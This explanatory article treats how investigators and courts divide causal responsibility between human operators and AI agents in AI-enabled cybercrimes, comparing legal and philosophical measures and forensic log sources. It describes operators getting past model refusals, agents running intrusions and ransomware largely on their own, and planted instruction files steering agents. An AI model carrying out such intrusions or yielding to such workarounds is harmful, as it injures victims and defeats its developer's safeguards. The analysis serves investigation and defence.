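# Apportioning causal contribution between human operator and AI model in AI-enabled crimes

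## What is being divided, and between whom

Apportioning causal contribution in an AI-enabled crime means working out how much of the crime came from the person and how much from the AI model. Criminals have used software for decades, but this question arose only when language models became able to draft a plan, carry out the steps and correct their own mistakes along the way.

In an invented case, an operator wants money and picks a mid-sized freight company that looks rich and badly defended. The operator gives an AI model the company's name and a goal, and connects the model to software that lets it run commands. The model refuses at first, but the operator gets past the refusal. Over one night the model runs about 300 commands, finds a weakness in the company's customer website, and stops to report it. The operator tells it to go on. The model gets in, lists the files it can reach, and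 stops again, then copies the customer records when the operator tells it to. In the morning the operator writes to the company and demands money to keep the records private, and the company pays.

The operator is the person who uses the model to commit the crime, and the freight company is the victim. The developer is the company that trained the model and, in this case, also runs the service the operator used to reach it. The model owns nothing, and no court can fine or jail it, so whatever share of the crime an investigator assigns to the model, any legal consequence must fall on a person or a company.

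### Answering and acting

A chatbot returns text in response to an operator's question, and nothing further happens until a person does something with that text. An agent is a model with a goal to pursue and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, distinguishes agents, which take actions directly, from other systems, which produce text or images for people to review.

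Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for the security company Bitdefender, describes an agentic loop as software that shows a model the outcome of each command and then executes whatever the model proposes next. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write that in one turn of the loop, the model makes a plan, picks a tool, acts, and evaluates the result before choosing what to do next. The model can take dozens of actions this way without a person typing anything.

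The loop allowed a handful of messages to produce 300 commands against the freight company. The operator faced only two decision points, moments when the operation waits for a person to choose or approve. With a chatbot, the operator would have had to copy each command across and each error message back by hand, and would have had 300 chances to stop.

An attack run through an agentic loop can look the same to the victim as one in which a person pastes text between the model and the victim's machines. Baciu investigated a September 2026 ransomware attack on a group of British schools (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The evidence pointed to an agentic loop in parts of the attack, but Baciu could not establish which model the attackers used or rule out that a person was pasting the text by hand.

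### Direction and execution

Direction means choosing the goal, the target and the plan, and approving the important steps. Execution means carrying out those steps by running commands, writing code and sending messages. In the freight company case, the operator supplied the goal, the target and both approvals. The model did nearly all the execution up to the ransom demand, which the operator wrote. But the model also supplied some of the direction, because it worked out how to get in, which the operator never specified. Describing the case as a human directing and a machine executing leaves out the model's part in the planning.

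*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) illustrates the range with three scenarios about hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause. In the first and most familiar, the hacktivist carries out the attack and the AI system only affects its content. In the second, an AI agent adds steps that the hacktivist would not have known to take, but a human still makes the operative decisions. In the third, the hacktivist selects a target, specifies a goal, launches the system and does nothing else. The freight company's attacker falls somewhere between the second and third scenarios, mostly because of those two approvals.

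Real cases near the far end are hard to interpret. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig assessed as the first ransomware operation that a language model ran end to end, including the ransom note. Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of attack code, and in one sequence the model went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. But Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions or settings, so it could not tell whether the operator had supplied the payment address in the ransom note or the model had reproduced a well-known example address from its training data. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode with Clark and a colleague, covers how the researchers identified a human attacker's direction as well as the agent. "End to end" therefore describes only the execution, and it remains unclear how much of the plan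 a person had written beforehand.

Such attacks are becoming less rare. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Sysdig's case followed in July. By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising companies on intrusions that attackers had largely automated with agents. In November, Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) described further campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools across several platforms.

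Baciu gives three categories that Bitdefender uses to sort attacks involving AI:

- In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malicious software, often in bulk.
- In an AI-assisted attack, people still build the tools themselves, but AI helps them do it faster.
- In an AI-operated attack, an AI system carries out the break-in: it decides which command to run, looks at what happened and changes course if needed.

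As Baciu points out, "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" describe how attackers make their tools, while "AI-operated" describes who or what runs the attack. One crime can therefore have two labels if AI both writes the malicious software and runs it. In the freight company case, AI operated the middle stage and humans handled the beginning and end. Baciu calls the school attack a hybrid because some stretches looked like a person at a keyboard and others like an automated loop. The scheme does not cover someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then commits a crime without using a computer again. An investigator can also choose the right label and still not know whether the attack would have failed without the AI.

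### Three questions in one

"How much did the AI do?" combines three questions. The first is what share of the work came from the model, including which parts of the planning and which steps. The second is what difference the model made, compared with what would have happened if the operator had not had it. The third is who is legally responsible for the crime, and under what rule.

The share of the work, the difference the model made and legal responsibility call for different evidence. With good logs, an investigator can largely settle the share of the work by counting the actions each party took. Logs don't record what would have happened if the operator had attacked the freight company without a model, so any finding about the difference the model made rests on an inference about what else the operator could have used. Legal responsibility depends on intent, duties and what each party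 could foresee, as well as on the facts about cause, and two countries may treat the same facts differently.

The answers can also conflict. Suppose the freight company's attacker had an older program that scans for exactly this weakness, and had used it in earlier break-ins. The model still did most of the work, but without it the company would have lost its records anyway, perhaps a day later. Now suppose the operator does everything by hand, gets stuck at one obstacle, and asks the model a single question. The model answers correctly, and the operator could not have got the answer from a search engine, forum or acquaintance. That answer is a tiny share of the work, which takes hundreds of steps, but the crime would fail without it. The operator's guilt is nearly the same in both cases, because the operator chose the company, meant to extort it and did so, but the developer's responsibility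 might differ a good deal.

In the version with the single answer, the crime fails without the model and also fails without the operator, so the whole outcome depends on each of them. The differences they make therefore don't add up to a whole the way shares of the work do, where whatever the model did not do, someone or something else did. Saying that the model caused 40 percent of the outcome means nothing definite until somebody specifies a formal measure that splits it.

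In the school attack, the model seems to have done much of the work but made little difference. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*, quotes Bitdefender's researchers as saying that the model did the repetitive work and that nothing in it needed skill or spending beyond what the attackers already had. This judgement about the attackers' ability does not quite settle how much difference the model made, because without it they might have worked more slowly or given up before they reached the other schools.

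Public arguments about AI-enabled crime often shift from how much of the work the AI did to how much difference it made. In November 2025 the developer Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which it estimated that its model Claude had done 80–90 percent of the work. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, found the figure hard to accept and added that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Her second point is about the difference Claude made, and it could be right even if Anthropic's figure is exact.

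Bengio and colleagues give a contrasting example of how a technology can matter little to a trend but be decisive in a particular crime. They judge that AI has contributed only modestly to the rise in theft of data and credentials, but note that some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without it.

Ordinary judgement does not separate these questions on its own. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which a user and an AI system together caused the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated the causal contribution of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When the user asked only for money and the AI system chose hacking as the means, participants rated the AI system as the greater cause, at about 80 against 51 for the user. When the user also specified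 the hacking, they rated the user higher, at 82 against 62, although the AI system still carried out the theft. They did so even though they saw no significant difference between how likely the losses would have been without the user and how likely they would have been without the AI system.

In both versions the ratings sum to well over 100, so participants were not dividing a fixed quantity. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI system. These results suggest that people see choosing the means as more causal than carrying them out, and that naming another company in the story can reduce how much they attribute to the person who typed the request. Short invented stories are weak evidence, though, of how a jury would treat a real defendant after weeks of testimony.

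Responsibility can involve several separate findings. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers cyber operations by states, distinguishes the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It holds that a finding on one does not imply a finding on another.

### Who needs the answer

An investigator mostly wants to know how much of the work the operator and the model each did, but first has to identify the operator. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the victim of a malicious agent sees the harmful interaction but has no direct way to connect it to the person responsible. The number of agents makes this harder. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts.

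A prosecutor asks about legal responsibility. The freight company's attacker is the obvious defendant, and the division of labour matters chiefly as proof of intent, because two approvals in the middle of the night are hard to explain innocently. The prosecutor may also have to consider whether anyone else was complicit.

If the freight company sues the developer, the civil court must also consider what difference the model made. According to Carro and Lagnado, the defendant must usually be a "but-for" cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without what the defendant did. In the version with the old scanning program, the company would have trouble meeting this requirement, however many commands the model ran.

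The developer needs to know what difference the model made so that it can tell whether a firmer refusal or an earlier account ban would have stopped the crime or only sent the operator to another tool. It often holds the best records, but it also has a stake in the answer because it may end up as the defendant.

Regulators ask what difference models make to crime overall, across many cases. Bengio and colleagues warn that this is hard to establish, because a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection. Regulators must also decide whether existing duties fit the way the work is now divided. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the European Union's duties fit poorly, because legislators wrote the rules with human operators and static software in mind.

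The investigator first chooses a measure of causal contribution, because it determines which records are worth gathering. The investigator then separates human actions from model actions in those records, counts the model's share of the planning and execution, and tests whether the crime would have happened without the model. Counting steps misses advice and encouragement, so the investigator reads the chat logs separately for these. Lawyers can then apply accomplice law and civil liability rules to the findings, which developers and regulators can also use to choose safeguards.

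## Choosing a measure of causal contribution

A measure of causal contribution is a rule for assigning each contributor a verdict or a number based on the facts of a crime. Lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists have proposed such rules, which conflict even in simple cases. A simplified version of the freight company theft, with three possible contributors, shows where the rules give different results.

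Let T be the operator's direction: picking the company, setting the goal and telling the model to go on. Let M be the model's work in breaking in and copying the records. Let P be the older scanning program, and assume, to keep the example small, that it can do everything the model did. The theft then needs T together with either M or P:

theft = T and (M or P)

T is present throughout, but the rest of the facts can take three forms:

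- No substitute: the operator has the model and nothing else.
- Both act: the operator runs the model and the program at the same time, and each copies all the records. This is overdetermination, where two or more causes are present and each is enough for the outcome.
- Unused fallback: the program stands ready in case the model fails, the model succeeds, and the program never runs. This is pre-emption, where one cause brings about the outcome while a fallback stands ready that would have done so instead.

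### The but-for test

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which are civil claims for wrongful harm. An investigator applies it by removing one contributor at a time and checking whether the theft still happens.

If M has no substitute, removing either T or M prevents the theft, so both are but-for causes. If M and P both act, neither tool is a but-for cause, even though together they copied all the records, because either would have copied them without the other. If P is an unused fallback, M does all the copying but is still not a but-for cause, because P would have copied the records in its absence. T is a but-for cause in all three cases.

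*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) describes three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. No single walker made the difference, so by the but-for test nobody caused the rescue. The same problem can arise when several AI models can do the same break-in. Each developer can truthfully say that the operator would have used another model, and a court that applied only the but-for test would have to excuse them all.

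The answer also depends on how narrowly the investigator describes the outcome. Suppose the program would have needed an extra day. In the fallback version, M fails the test if the outcome is that the company lost its records, but passes if the outcome is that the company lost them that night. Both descriptions are accurate, so the investigator should choose one before running the test and state what the operator had to fall back on.

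For a developer deciding whether to ban an account, though, M's failure is exactly the useful answer.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers devised a test of causation that handles overdetermination. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated it in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from the 1980s as the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that all occurred, that together were enough for the outcome, and that would not have been enough without it.

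When both tools act, the set {T, M} is enough for the theft and {T} alone is not, so M is a cause. P is a cause for the same reason, through the set {T, P}, and T is necessary in both sets. M needs to be necessary within only one sufficient set, whatever other sufficient sets there were. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) reports that Wright calls this weak necessity. Wright calls what the but-for test requires strong necessity.

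The unused fallback is a harder case. M passes because of the set {T, M}. P should fail because it never ran, but it was ready on the operator's computer, and direction plus a ready program also looks like a sufficient set.

Halpern makes this kind of objection with an example that Wright had also considered. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can act. Poisoned tea and a person who drinks it seem sufficient for a death, which would make Claire a cause of this one. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern's underlying complaint is that nobody has defined "sufficient". He replies that adding Wright's condition does not make the set of conditions any more sufficient, because Pamela dies either way, and that there is no obvious end to the conditions one could add, such as that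 Pamela was not immune or that nobody gave her an antidote.

The complaint seems right in theory, though it may matter little in practice. An investigator who can see that the program never ran can exclude it from the set, but only by adding a condition that the NESS test doesn't contain, namely that the program must have run.

### Actual causes in a structural model

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a more formal definition. The analyst begins by writing down a model of the case (a causal model, not an AI model), which consists of a list of variables and, for each one, an equation that fixes its value from the others. The analyst can then intervene, which means setting a variable by hand and leaving the other equations alone. As Halpern sets the definition out, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

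1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, meaning some setting of the variables off to the side, the outcome depends on X. With X in place the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even if the analyst applies only part of it or puts variables on the path from X to the outcome back to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so that "the model broke in and the operator sneezed" does not count.

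A value of 1 means that an event happened, and 0 means that it did not. When both tools act, T, M and P are all 1. Under the contingency P = 0, the theft happens if M = 1 but not if M = 0, so M is an actual cause. P is also an actual cause, by the same argument with M and P swapped. Halpern reaches the same result for a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start the fire.

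The unused fallback requires one more variable. Let P now mean that the program stands ready, and let R mean that it runs, which happens only if the operator is directing the attack, the program is ready and the model has not delivered. The program did not run, so R = 0. With R held at 0, the theft depends on M, so M is an actual cause even though it failed the but-for test. To test whether P is also a cause, the analyst considers the contingency M = 0, under which the theft occurs if the program is ready but not if it is absent. But R lies on the path from P to the theft, and when the analyst returns R to its actual value of 0, with M still at 0, the theft no longer occurs, so P fails the second condition.

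Without the variable R, M and P would play symmetrical roles in the equations, and both would count as causes. Halpern concludes more generally that anyone who argues that one potential cause pre-empted another needs a variable whose value would differ between the two stories. In a shooting, that variable might be the side from which the bullet entered. In the freight company case, it is whether the program ran, which the operator's computer may have recorded.

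Halpern also stresses that a verdict holds only relative to the causal model, and that people can reasonably disagree about which model fits. In one of Wright's examples, one firm discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only have discharged all 15 units or none, the smaller polluter is not a cause under the structural definition. It is a cause if the larger polluter could have discharged 4 units, because those 4 would be enough to cause injury only in combination with the other firm's 13. Similarly, when an AI model and a second tool each supply part of what a crime needs, whether the second tool counts as a cause can depend on whether the AI model could have supplied less.

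The definition has also changed over time. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) calls this family of definitions by far the most influential, but notes dozens of papers that attempt to improve on it and a series of revisions, the latest by Halpern alone in 2015 and 2016. An expert witness who relies on the definition should state which version they are using.

### Degree of responsibility

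Everything so far returns a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. A contributor that is not an actual cause has degree of responsibility 0. An actual cause has degree

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that the analyst must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on that contributor. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, k is 0, and each winning voter's degree is 1.

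If M has no substitute, the theft already depends on both T and M, so each has degree 1. When both tools act, the analyst must switch off P before the theft depends on M, so k is 1 and M's degree is 1/2. P also has degree 1/2, and T has degree 1. The three degrees sum to 2, so they are not shares of a whole.

In the case of the unused fallback, M's degree can defensibly be either 1 or 1/2. If the analyst holds R at its actual value of 0, nothing has changed, so k is 0 and M's degree is 1. But deleting M then describes a world in which the model fails and the program is ready but, for no reason, does not run. An analyst may rule that world out as unreasonable. The analyst must then remove the program instead, which counts as one change and lowers M's degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach the same two answers for a child who shatters a bottle with a rock just before a friend's equally accurate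 rock arrives. The answer of 1/2 is probably more useful to an investigator because it reflects the presence of the waiting program, whereas 1 is also the answer when there is no substitute.

The measure is crude in other ways. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and discusses variants that give variables different weights or make the degree fall faster as k grows. The measure also does not reflect how much work the model did. If the crime fails without the model, M has degree 1 whether the model ran 300 commands or answered a single question.

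Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame for people who act without knowing all the facts. It averages the person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one. Suppose a developer leaves a suspicious account open, thinking it equally likely that the operator will attack with no other tool or with the old program running alongside. The developer's degree of responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the degree of blame is 3/4. A lawyer could argue that the developer should have known the operator had no other tool, in which case the degree of blame would be 1.

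Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intent, which is distinct from belief. If the thief were instead a security tester hired by the freight company to attempt the same break-in, giving the same orders and leading the model to run the same commands, every measure would return the same result for the copying of the records. Halpern describes a way to include moral judgement by ranking situations from more to less normal and ignoring far-fetched contingencies. With a suitable ranking, someone who negligently spills petrol is a cause of the fire if a passer-by carelessly drops a cigarette in it, but not if the passer-by does so out of malice. However, the analyst chooses the ranking, and Halpern concedes that an analyst could defeat any causal claim this way.

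### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised this measure in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players produce something together and someone has to value each player's part. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the formula:

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of players, the sum runs over every group S that includes player i, and |S| is the size of the group. For the theft, v(S) is 1 if the group is sufficient to commit it and 0 if not. This is the only formula that satisfies Shapley's axioms, which require that the players' values add up to the value of the whole group, that interchangeable players get equal values, and that values from separate games add together.

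An equivalent way to calculate it is to imagine the contributors arriving in a random order and to credit whichever one completes the crime. With only T and M there are two orders, and whichever arrives second completes the theft, so each gets 1/2.

With P as a third player, there are six orders. M completes the theft only in the order T, M, P, and P completes it only in the order T, P, M. In the other four, at least one tool comes before T, so T completes it. T's share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and M and P get 1/6 each. The formula gives the same share for M, because the only group in which M makes a difference is {T, M}, and its weight is (1! × 1!)/3! = 1/6.

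The result depends heavily on who counts as a player. If m interchangeable tools could each have done the job, T completes the theft unless T arrives first, so T gets m/(m + 1) and each tool gets 1/(m(m + 1)). With ten tools, the model's value is 1/110. Splitting the operator's direction into two players, one for choosing the target and one for approving the break-in, also lowers the model's value. If the model has no substitute, all three players are necessary and its value falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A developer facing a claim therefore has an incentive to propose a long list of players.

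The calculation also ignores who acted. The function v records only which groups would have been enough, so the program gets 1/6 even when it never runs. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects, and an evaluation made in advance is poorly suited to judging what happened on a particular occasion. An analyst can leave the program out because it stayed idle, which returns M's share to 1/2, but the formula doesn't require this.

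The results for the three versions are as follows.

| Measure | No substitute | Both act | Unused fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | T and M are causes | Only T is a cause | Only T is a cause |
| NESS test | T and M are causes | T, M and P are causes | T and M are causes; P is disputed |
| Actual cause in a structural model | T and M are causes | T, M and P are causes | T and M are causes, if the causal model includes whether P ran |
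| Degree of responsibility | T 1, M 1 | T 1, M 1/2, P 1/2 | T 1, M 1 or 1/2, P 0 |
| Shapley value | T 1/2, M 1/2 | T 2/3, M 1/6, P 1/6 | T 2/3, M 1/6, P 1/6, or T 1/2, M 1/2 if P is not a player |

### Whether causation comes in degrees

All these fractions assume that one thing can contribute more than another to the same outcome, and philosophers dispute whether that makes sense.

Braham and van Hees argue that causal contribution comes in degrees. They accept that a contributor either is or is not necessary within any one sufficient set, but it can be necessary in several sets, and those can be counted. When both tools act, the sufficient sets are {T, M}, {T, P} and {T, M, P}. T is necessary in all three, M only in {T, M} and P only in {T, P}, so a simple count gives T 3/5 and the tools 1/5 each. If the analyst admits only sets in which every member is necessary, {T, M, P} drops out and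 the same count gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. People who agree to count sets can therefore still get different fractions for the same theft. Braham and van Hees prefer to keep the larger sets, and they favour a generalised form of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

Kaiserman (2016) argues in *Causal Contribution* that causing something is all or nothing, but that several causes can contribute to different extents to causing it together. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, compare this to Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman co-writing the novel *Good Omens*: neither was more of an author than the other, but one may have had more of the ideas. On their measure, a cause's contribution is the probability of the outcome given that cause and the background conditions, divided by the sum of those probabilities for all the joint causes.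 If a driver's drunkenness alone made a crash 90 percent likely and a rainstorm alone made it 20 percent likely, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and the rain 0.18.

Suppose that in the version with no substitute, the operator's direction (T) alone gave the theft a 60 percent chance, since the operator might have managed without the model, and the model's availability (M) alone gave it 20 percent, since somebody else might have used the model against the company. T then contributed 0.75 and M 0.25. If the operator had also had a skilled friend to call on, T alone might have given the theft a 95 percent chance, and M's contribution would drop to about 0.17 although the model did nothing differently. If the fallback were certain to work and the analyst treated it as part of the background, T would be sufficient alone and M would no longer be a cause. Beebee and Kaiserman accept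 that their measure is very sensitive to facts outside the contributor's own conduct. That sensitivity may be tolerable for some purposes, but it looks awkward for liability. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, nevertheless argues that a defendant in a tort case should pay only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to the loss. Juries in civil claims also consider factors other than causal contribution when they assign percentages.

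Carolina Sartorio, the best-known opponent of degrees of causal contribution, argues in *More of a Cause?* (2020) that they are an illusion. Sartorio's short summary of the article, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, explains why with a bean dish. Black beans make up much of the dish but could be replaced with any other beans, while cilantro is a small part of it that no other herb could replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary, and Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more overall.

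AI-enabled crimes include both kinds of contribution. The model in the British school attack resembles the beans, because it did repetitive work that the attackers could apparently have done without it. A model resembles the cilantro when it gives a stuck operator the one answer available nowhere else.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, also reject degrees of causation, although Beebee had co-written the defence of the probability formula. They imagine a philosophy paper with three authors. A had the idea but did almost no work, B put in most of the hours on tasks anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions, but a single figure for "amount of causing" would hide all of them. They recommend citing the relevant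 fact directly. If A deserves thanks because the paper would not exist without A's idea, people can say so without adding that A was therefore "more of a cause". An operator who supplies a goal and a model that carries it out divide the work much as A and B do.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue in *Degrees of Token Causality* that degrees of causation can be useful without coming from one correct measure. They cite experiments in which people give contributors consistent ratings on graded scales. In a cooking contest where one high score is enough to win, participants rate each of three high scorers as less of a cause than a lone high scorer. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's definition closely predicts such ratings. Illari and colleagues also argue that a middling rating need not express doubt, because some participants in one set of studies were completely certain that something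 was a weak cause.

Illari and colleagues seem right that people think of causation in degrees, and a rough ranking helps a scientist choose among a hundred possible causes. But they agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility. For a criminal investigation, this agreement matters more than the remaining disagreement. Whichever side is right, an expert who reports "one sixth" has to state what the figure measures, which contributors it covers and what assumptions it rests on.

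### Which measure for which question

None of these measures shows how much of the work each contributor did. When M has no substitute, its results on the but-for test, the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value stay the same however many commands the model ran. Shapley values reflect how easily the others could have managed without each contributor, though it is tempting to read them as shares of the work because they add up to 1. An investigator who wants the share of the work should follow Baron and colleagues' advice and count the work directly, with separate counts for planning decisions and executed steps.

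The but-for test is suited to measuring the difference the model made, provided that the investigator specifies the outcome and what the operator would have done without the model. Where the evidence supports only a probability, the investigator can make the same comparison by estimating the probability of causation or, across many users, by using uplift trials. The degree of responsibility is a useful supplement because it distinguishes a model that had one substitute operating alongside it from a model that had ten.

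For legal responsibility, the but-for test is the natural starting point, and if the model passes it, no more complex test is needed. If the model fails only because another tool was also used or was available as a fallback, the NESS test or a structural model can show whether it was still a cause. The structural model is safer when the fallback was not used, because it requires the analyst to state what evidence distinguishes the tool that was used from the fallback. Intent, duty and foresight then require separate evidence. The Shapley value is useful for the narrower task of dividing a fixed sum among parties who have already agreed on who should be included.

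## Gathering records and separating human from model actions

To count the work directly, an investigator needs a record of who did what, and up to three parties may hold one. In the freight company case, the developer's servers hold the operator's messages and the model's replies. The operator's laptop probably holds a copy, because many programs that connect a model to a command line save their sessions. The freight company has logs from its website and file server, where the model's commands appear as requests from an unfamiliar address.

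The developer's log is usually the strongest of these records, because it covers how actions were directed as well as how they were carried out, and the operator cannot edit it. Files on the laptop may cover more, but the operator can delete or rewrite them. The freight company's logs are good evidence of which commands reached its systems but poor evidence of who or what chose them.

Investigators often learn of a case only by luck. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) covers several operations in which attackers used commercial models. All of them were discovered because the attacker made a security mistake, such as leaving a server exposed, or because a developer was monitoring its own service, and none were found by the victims' defences. According to Check Point Research, current defences miss a model's commands because they look too much like skilled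 human work. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample that mostly leaves out careful operators.

### The developer's logs

A developer that runs its own service receives everything the operator's software sends to the model and generates every reply. Its log can include the goal, the refusal, each proposed command and both approvals, with the time of each. The operator's direction of the model is easiest to see in these records because the operator had to put it into words.

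In the log, some message formats give the "user" label both to instructions the operator typed and to command output that an agentic loop returned to the model. The freight company log has about 300 "user" messages, but the operator typed only a handful of them. The log also contains commands that the model proposed, which the operator's software may have changed or never run. If the same command appears in the victim's records a moment later, the investigator can treat it as executed.

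How long developers keep these logs depends on their policies and their customers' contracts, and under some business contracts they store very little. An investigator should therefore ask the developer to preserve the account's records before starting the slower process of getting legal access to them.

One developer's log may cover only part of a crime. Check Point Research describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the operator used Anthropic's Claude Code for the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The operator then used that analysis to set new tasks for Claude. An investigator with only Anthropic's log could mistake those tasks for the operator's own ideas. EvilTokens, a phishing service that Check Point Research also describes, uses open models on one host to sift stolen email and draft fraudulent messages, and uses an OpenAI model only to translate.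 OpenAI's log would contain harmless-looking translation requests from the service's software, with little sign of the customer committing the fraud.

The name on the account can also be wrong. Bissa Scanner, an operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, searched victims' files for the keys to their accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Check Point Research thinks the attackers probably meant to use these keys in later crimes, which would then appear in the developer's logs under the legitimate account holder's name. Sysdig reconstructed another intrusion, in which the attacker used stolen credentials to enter a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and run AI models through it. The billing details in such a case identify the victim. The prompts may be good evidence of what someone asked the model to do, but the investigator has to identify that person from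 other evidence, such as sign-in addresses and seized devices.

Developers also decide how much of a log outsiders see. When Anthropic disclosed the Claude espionage campaign in November 2025, it published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that others could look for in their own records. Independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason, according to Check Point Research. The omission left outsiders with little to check, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. A developer facing a lawsuit could make its model look like a minor tool by releasing the operator's instructions without the plans that the model proposed between them. A defendant could exaggerate the model's role by releasing only the plans. Excerpts are therefore weak evidence unless someone independent has examined the complete sessions.

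### Prompt logs on the operator's machines

Agent programs and coding assistants leave records on the computers where they run. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, describes a collection of prompt logs that Cisco's security research group, Talos, gathered from attackers' machines. The machines were running applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found three categories of use:

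- Some operators used a model as a software engineer to write malicious code.
- Some used it to run criminal operations and campaigns on a larger scale.
- Many used it to look for security flaws, including for bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws.

Prompts in the last category can look much the same whether the person means to report a flaw or exploit it, so an investigator also needs evidence of what the person did next.

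Two episodes in the collection show why an investigator needs the whole sequence of sessions. In one, the operator abandoned a restricted model for an uncensored version, which completed the task. A log limited to the original model would leave out the completed task. In the other, the operator was building tools to overwhelm websites with traffic, and the model objected only after the tools existed. A late excerpt from that log would show a model resisting the request. The collection can't show how common each use is among more careful criminals, because it comes from people who left their logs behind and covers models that run in the cloud.

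Investigators can also find prompt logs on servers that attackers control, which is where researchers recovered the record of the Mexican breach. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. These allowed Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team to identify both the model, DeepSeek, and the program running it, Hermes Agent.

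Investigators may recover thousands of files and still be unable to tell whether a human or a model wrote most of them. In *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026), Talos examined 6,360 files from the exposed server of a group that had tried to break into a Vietnamese government server. It found strong signs that AI had helped create 209 of them, about 3 percent. The rest had mixed, inconclusive or possibly AI-assisted characteristics, so counting them as human work would be a mistake. The logs contained many records of scanning but much less evidence of successful break-ins. An investigator who accepted every success that a scanning tool reported would overstate what the human or the model had achieved.

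Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, show in more detail what an agent leaves on a disk. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, control a browser and take instructions through messaging apps. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder:

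- Session transcripts were the richest source. They contain the conversation, the model's written reasoning, and its tool calls.
- Configuration files show which model the operator chose and what permissions it had. Older copies can reveal whether the operator changed those permissions before the crime.
- Schedules show which tasks the agent was due to start without a new message, and separate logs show when those tasks ran.
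- Runtime logs are in a temporary folder outside the main one and may not last.

OpenClaw can also hold risky actions until a person approves them. Each approval is a human decision, so an investigator should look for approvals as well as commands. If the operator turned this feature off, that choice is also evidence of direction, though it shows less than an approval would about what the operator knew of any particular step.

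Investigators can easily miss standing instructions, which many agent programs load from a file at the start of each session so that the operator does not have to retype them. In the Mexican breach, Check Point Research found that the model took steps that were consistent with such a file but that nobody had prompted during the sessions. An investigator who read only the prompts would attribute to the model initiative that came partly from the operator. Investigators can also attribute too much to the operator. If an outsider plants an instruction file in a shared software project, an innocent programmer who opens the project may appear to have ordered whatever the agent does.

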